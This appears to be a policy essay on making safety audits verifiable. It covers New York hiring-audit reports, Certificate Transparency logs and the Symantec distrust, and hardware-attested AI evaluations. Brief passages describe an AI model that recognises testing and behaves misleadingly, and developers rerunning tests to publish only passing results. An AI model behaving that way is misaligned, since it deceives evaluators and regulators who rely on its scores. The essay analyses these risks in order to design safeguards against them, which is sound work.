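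A common format would help most in New York. Employers there publish their audits as documents, slides or web pages anywhere on their sites, and some replace last year's audit with the new one at the same address. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and copying the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection, a standard machine-readable format and a version number for each tool. Software could then catch many errors when an audit is submitted. For example, 54% of the audits they studied contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Some tables listed a selection rate that didn't match the numbers of people beside it.

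Weekly figures would also be noisy. Suppose a tool advances 20% of men and 20% of women in the long run, and 50 of each apply every week. By chance alone, one sex's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's in about 56% of weeks. Over a year, with 2,600 applicants of each sex, the rates would almost never differ that much. A regulator that reacted to every weekly failure would spend its time on fair tools. An employer that could choose which weeks to publish could also make an unfair tool look fair. DCWP would therefore have to require employers to publish every week's counts, and judge tools by the running total.

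Continuous attestation would also need people to review the reports. DCWP missed most of the potential problems in the audits of 32 companies, and weekly reports from those companies would total 1,664 a year. Software could do the first check, but a person would still have to notice if an auditor wasn't independent or the applicant data was made up.

Weekly reports wouldn't show which of the employers that publish nothing are required to report. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the law's scope by what a tool does, so that it would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however an employer says it uses the score. With that change and a list of vendors' customers, DCWP could identify employers that should have reported but hadn't.

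When a result looks wrong, the regulator needs access to the evidence behind it. DCWP can subpoena applicants' records, and the AI Office can run its own tests. In California, the emergency services office can learn a company's conclusions from a summary, but it would need the test settings and raw results to judge whether those conclusions were justified.

A bad result also has to lead to a response. If a model's resistance to jailbreaks fell from 99% to 90% in a week, SB 53 would require a response only if the company's own framework did. New York's law would require no response if an impact ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The EU code comes closest to defining a response, because it already calls for a new model report when a company has reason to doubt its safety argument. A weekly result could trigger that report if the AI Office and the company had agreed in advance which result would count.

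## Certificate Transparency and attestable audits: reports that outsiders can check

New York's regulator can check only the hiring audits that employers publish, and it has no list of those they withhold. Certificate Transparency, a system for recording website certificates, largely avoids this problem. Issuers automatically add certificates to public logs that anyone can search, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging. In 2015 the logs exposed bad practices at Symantec, one of the largest issuers, and browsers eventually stopped trusting its certificates.

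### How one bad issuer can endanger every website

A website certificate is a file that links a web address to a public key. When someone visits google.com, the browser uses the certificate to confirm that it has reached Google and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. A trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any website, so one careless authority can endanger visitors to any of those sites.

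In June 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and later issued at least 531 false certificates. Attackers used one of them to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July but didn't revoke the Google certificate, which became publicly known only when someone posted it on 28 August.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report on the break-in at DigiNotar, found that the company generally kept its logs on the servers that the hacker controlled. Somebody had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out further activity. Nobody could list all the false certificates, and people could no longer rely on the genuine ones either.

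### How the public logs work

According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, a certificate authority sends a draft of each certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations, before issuing it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate, and Chrome and Safari require at least two. Programs called monitors read the new entries and can alert a website's owner to any certificate for its address. This makes a bad certificate hard to hide, although an authority can still issue one.

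They would be much less useful if an operator could quietly delete an entry. To prevent this, each log combines the fingerprints of its entries in a hash tree. Suppose a log has four entries, and H stands for the fingerprint of whatever is in the brackets:

g = H(entry 1, entry 2)

h = H(entry 3, entry 4)

k = H(g, h)

The operator signs and publishes k, the "root" of the tree. The log later grows to seven entries. If the three new entries have the combined fingerprint l, the new root is

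new root = H(k, l)

A monitor that kept the old root requests l from the log, calculates H(k, l) and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the operator deletes entry 3. This changes h, which changes k and therefore the new root. To pass the check, the operator would have to find a false value of l that gives the new root when combined with the *old* k, and a good hash function makes that infeasible. The monitor would therefore know that somebody had altered the log.

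The number of fingerprints needed for the check grows slowly with the log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling show in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a log with n entries needs at most log₂(n) + 1, with the logarithm rounded up, so a log with a billion entries needs at most 31.

An operator could still cheat by showing one version of the log to monitors and a different one to everybody else, since each version would pass the check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust operators not to do this. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes it harder, and monitors can catch it if they compare the roots they have received.

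### From one Google certificate to the end of trust in Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's certificate authority Thawte created a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in Certificate Transparency logs and announced the discovery four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec had created the certificate during an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

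After an investigation, Symantec reported 23 test certificates that its staff had issued without the website owners' knowledge. Google then found several more questionable certificates in Certificate Transparency logs with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more for existing websites and 2,458 for addresses that had never been registered. At the time, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, but Google told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

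In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, many containing the word "test", as Symantec later acknowledged. Google questioned Symantec about its share, and said the number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without properly supervising them.

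Symantec had annual audits throughout. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* shows that the 2015 audits reported serious faults, including missing or invalid audits for three of five authorities run by partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, admits that it did not object when it received those reports. These warnings had little effect until outsiders found bad certificates in the logs.

Removing Symantec was difficult because it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates as of January 2015. A sudden ban would have filled the web with error messages and taught people to ignore them, so the browser makers agreed to withdraw trust in stages, as Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when full logging began. That October it began rejecting the rest, and Mozilla planned the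 same steps for Firefox. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

One website owner complained on Google's mailing list that the company was hurting "innocent bystanders", who had to replace certificates through no fault of their own. The complaint was fair, although the final plan gave them between seven and thirteen months. Many agencies already used Microsoft's GCC High, so FedRAMP faced a similar problem, and it approved the product. The browser makers showed that they could gradually withdraw trust even from a company that much of the web depended on.

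Google had several interests in the case, since it made the browser, ran some of the logs and owned the website named in the first certificate. But its rivals could look up the same certificates, so readers didn't have to rely on Google's account.

### Why the logs worked, and when they don't

The violation was clear because Google either had or hadn't requested a certificate for google.com. NIST's tests of cryptographic algorithms have similarly definite answers. Website owners also had a strong reason to watch for certificates in their own names, and researchers such as Ayer could search the logs without permission. Browser makers could punish an authority by making its certificates useless. Zeltser (2026), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, similarly credits visibility and active enforcement, along with short-lived certificates, for keeping the system going through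 a decade of failures.

A public log is of little use if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, and put them in the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates, yet it didn't notice these until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its software did not send alerts for this kind of certificate. It had also left alerts off for some of its addresses, because there were too many for its staff to review. A regulator receiving thousands of weekly AI safety reports could easily have the same problem.

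Logging also can't stop an attacker who tricks an authority. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs found 32 unauthorised certificates after hackers took over parts of the internet's address system for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that the targets included major services. The logs helped investigators find the certificates, but only after the authorities had issued them.

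But when logging is compulsory, a lack of log entries can be good evidence. In October 2026 a researcher showed that the authority eMudhra had generated eight signing keys so badly that anyone could have worked them out from public certificates since April 2025. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the logs contained no entries for the affected keys in that period, so attackers could not have used the keys against browsers that require logging. DigiNotar's investigators couldn't draw that conclusion from its private logs. Other software often doesn't require logging, so its users couldn't be sure that the eMudhra keys hadn't been used against them.

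Browser makers plan to build logging into the certificate itself. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects the new certificates to be in use by about the end of 2027.

### How an attestable audit would work

Laurie and colleagues point out that the same kind of log could hold any sort of data, which would include AI safety test results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines such a log with trusted execution environments, the protected hardware that Knoblauch and Großmann also wanted to use. The design lets a developer keep its model secret and an auditor keep the test questions secret.

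1. The protected environment starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The hardware signs a statement that identifies this software and contains a new encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its files to the environment. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The environment takes a fingerprint of the model and the test, runs the test and calculates a single overall score.
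4. The hardware signs a statement linking the fingerprints to the score, and the environment publishes it in a public log.
5. When a customer wants to use the model, another protected environment loads it and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, the environment shuts down. If they match, the customer gets each answer with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

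The last step would let a customer's software check automatically which version of a model had answered and which results applied to it. This would solve a problem OpenAI's customers had in August, when two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use under the same name.

It would also make monitoring for misuse harder. The customer's prompts stay encrypted until they reach the protected environment, which is good for privacy, but the developer can't read them and would have to run any monitoring software inside the environment too.

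### What the prototype achieved

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The protected environment ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) with limited memory, so they compressed the model to fit. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on two unprotected CPU set-ups and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

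| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Unprotected, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Unprotected GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Protection roughly doubled the cost of running the model on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices suggest that this figure compares the GPU with an *unprotected* CPU:

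unprotected CPU ÷ GPU = $2.61 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 22

protected CPU ÷ GPU = $5.80 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 48

"Attestable Audits" predicts that a version using GPUs with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the price of ordinary GPU use. The researchers haven't built this version, and they note that these GPUs could not yet work together to run models too large for one GPU, which include the leading models.

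For a simple test, speed is a bigger obstacle than price. A test of 1,000 short conversations with 3,000 tokens each would cost about $174 on the prototype, but it would take 19 days on one machine, compared with about four hours on the GPU. A developer could split the conversations among several machines to finish within a week, but couldn't split one long agent task this way because each step depends on the last.

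Less obviously, testing a compressed model can understate what the full model can do. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the full model answered 58.9% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 51.4% for the compressed one in the protected environment. Part of the gap arose because the two could process different amounts of text. If the questions had been about biological weapons, the signed score would have made the model on sale look less capable than it was.

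Researchers have broken some protected hardware with attacks such as Heckler and BadRAM, so even a valid signature is not absolute proof. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would reduce that dependence, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model or the questions.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

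Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a manufacturer. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South and colleagues (2024) proposed using them for AI evaluations. A developer could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced the published results, without revealing the model. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation to create, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described them as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. If a proof took 100 times as long as their prototype, the test of 1,000 conversations would need more than five years on one machine. For now, these proofs suit small models and short tests better than weekly reports on the leading systems. Even a very fast proof would establish only the same facts as a hardware signature.

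### What a signature proves

If the hardware is sound, the signature proves that a specific model got a specific score on a specific test. A developer couldn't invent the score, as DeepDelver alleges Delve did with its SOC 2 test results, or attach it to a different model.

The signature doesn't show that the test measures safety. If ACME ran its leak detector in a protected environment, the hardware would sign the same 0.3%, and the detector would miss the same leaks. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also behave as misleadingly there as in any other test.

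Keeping the questions secret protects them but also makes the test harder to judge. The public would see the test's fingerprint and an overall score, but not the questions or the model's answers. METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after people had read what the model did, and readers of a signed score couldn't review the model's work that way. Publishing the questions once the auditor retires the test would partly solve this problem. Anyone could then confirm that the questions match the fingerprint in the log and decide whether they were any good.

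The signature also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test. In the prototype's experiments, the compressed model gave toxic replies 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the time, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute small differences like these to chance. If the limit were 1.9%, a developer could discard the two failing results and publish the passing one with a genuine signature.

### How to make failed runs visible

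Medical researchers have a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many journals require them to register a trial before it begins. An AI developer could likewise register each test in the public log before running it. The entry would contain the fingerprints of the model and the test, the settings, the pass mark, and the number and dates of the planned runs. The developer then couldn't change the pass mark after seeing the score, or present the best of ten runs as the only one.

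The log would also need an entry for every run, made before anyone knows the result. Schnabl and colleagues' design partly meets this need, because the environment publishes a signed statement when it starts up. But it hasn't yet received the model or the test, so the statement can't identify them. A second entry, made after both have arrived, would fix this. The environment could refuse to begin the test until the log had returned a signed timestamp, much as Chrome refuses a certificate without one. If no result followed, everyone would see that the run's result was missing.

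Some results would be missing only because a computer crashed. The rules could let the developer repeat a crashed run, with an explanation, but count any other missing result as a failure.

A developer could still rehearse the test on its own computers without logging the results, and do an official run only once it expected to pass. To prevent this, the auditor would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The developer could also make a trivial change to a model that had failed, which would give it a new fingerprint and an apparently clean record. The log should therefore group results by product and include every version submitted, so that readers could see, for example, that the version on sale was the sixth and that the first five had failed.

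Publishing a failure immediately could help attackers, as the disappearing website seals did. The environment could instead immediately log a fingerprint of the result combined with some random data, so that nobody could guess the score from the fingerprint. The developer would reveal the result after a short, fixed period for repairs. If the developer changed the score in the meantime, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

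None of this would happen reliably if logging were optional, because a developer with bad results could stay out of the log. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them. A large buyer could create a similar incentive for AI developers. For example, FedRAMP could accept only results from registered runs, and agencies' software could reject answers from a model whose fingerprint was not in the log.
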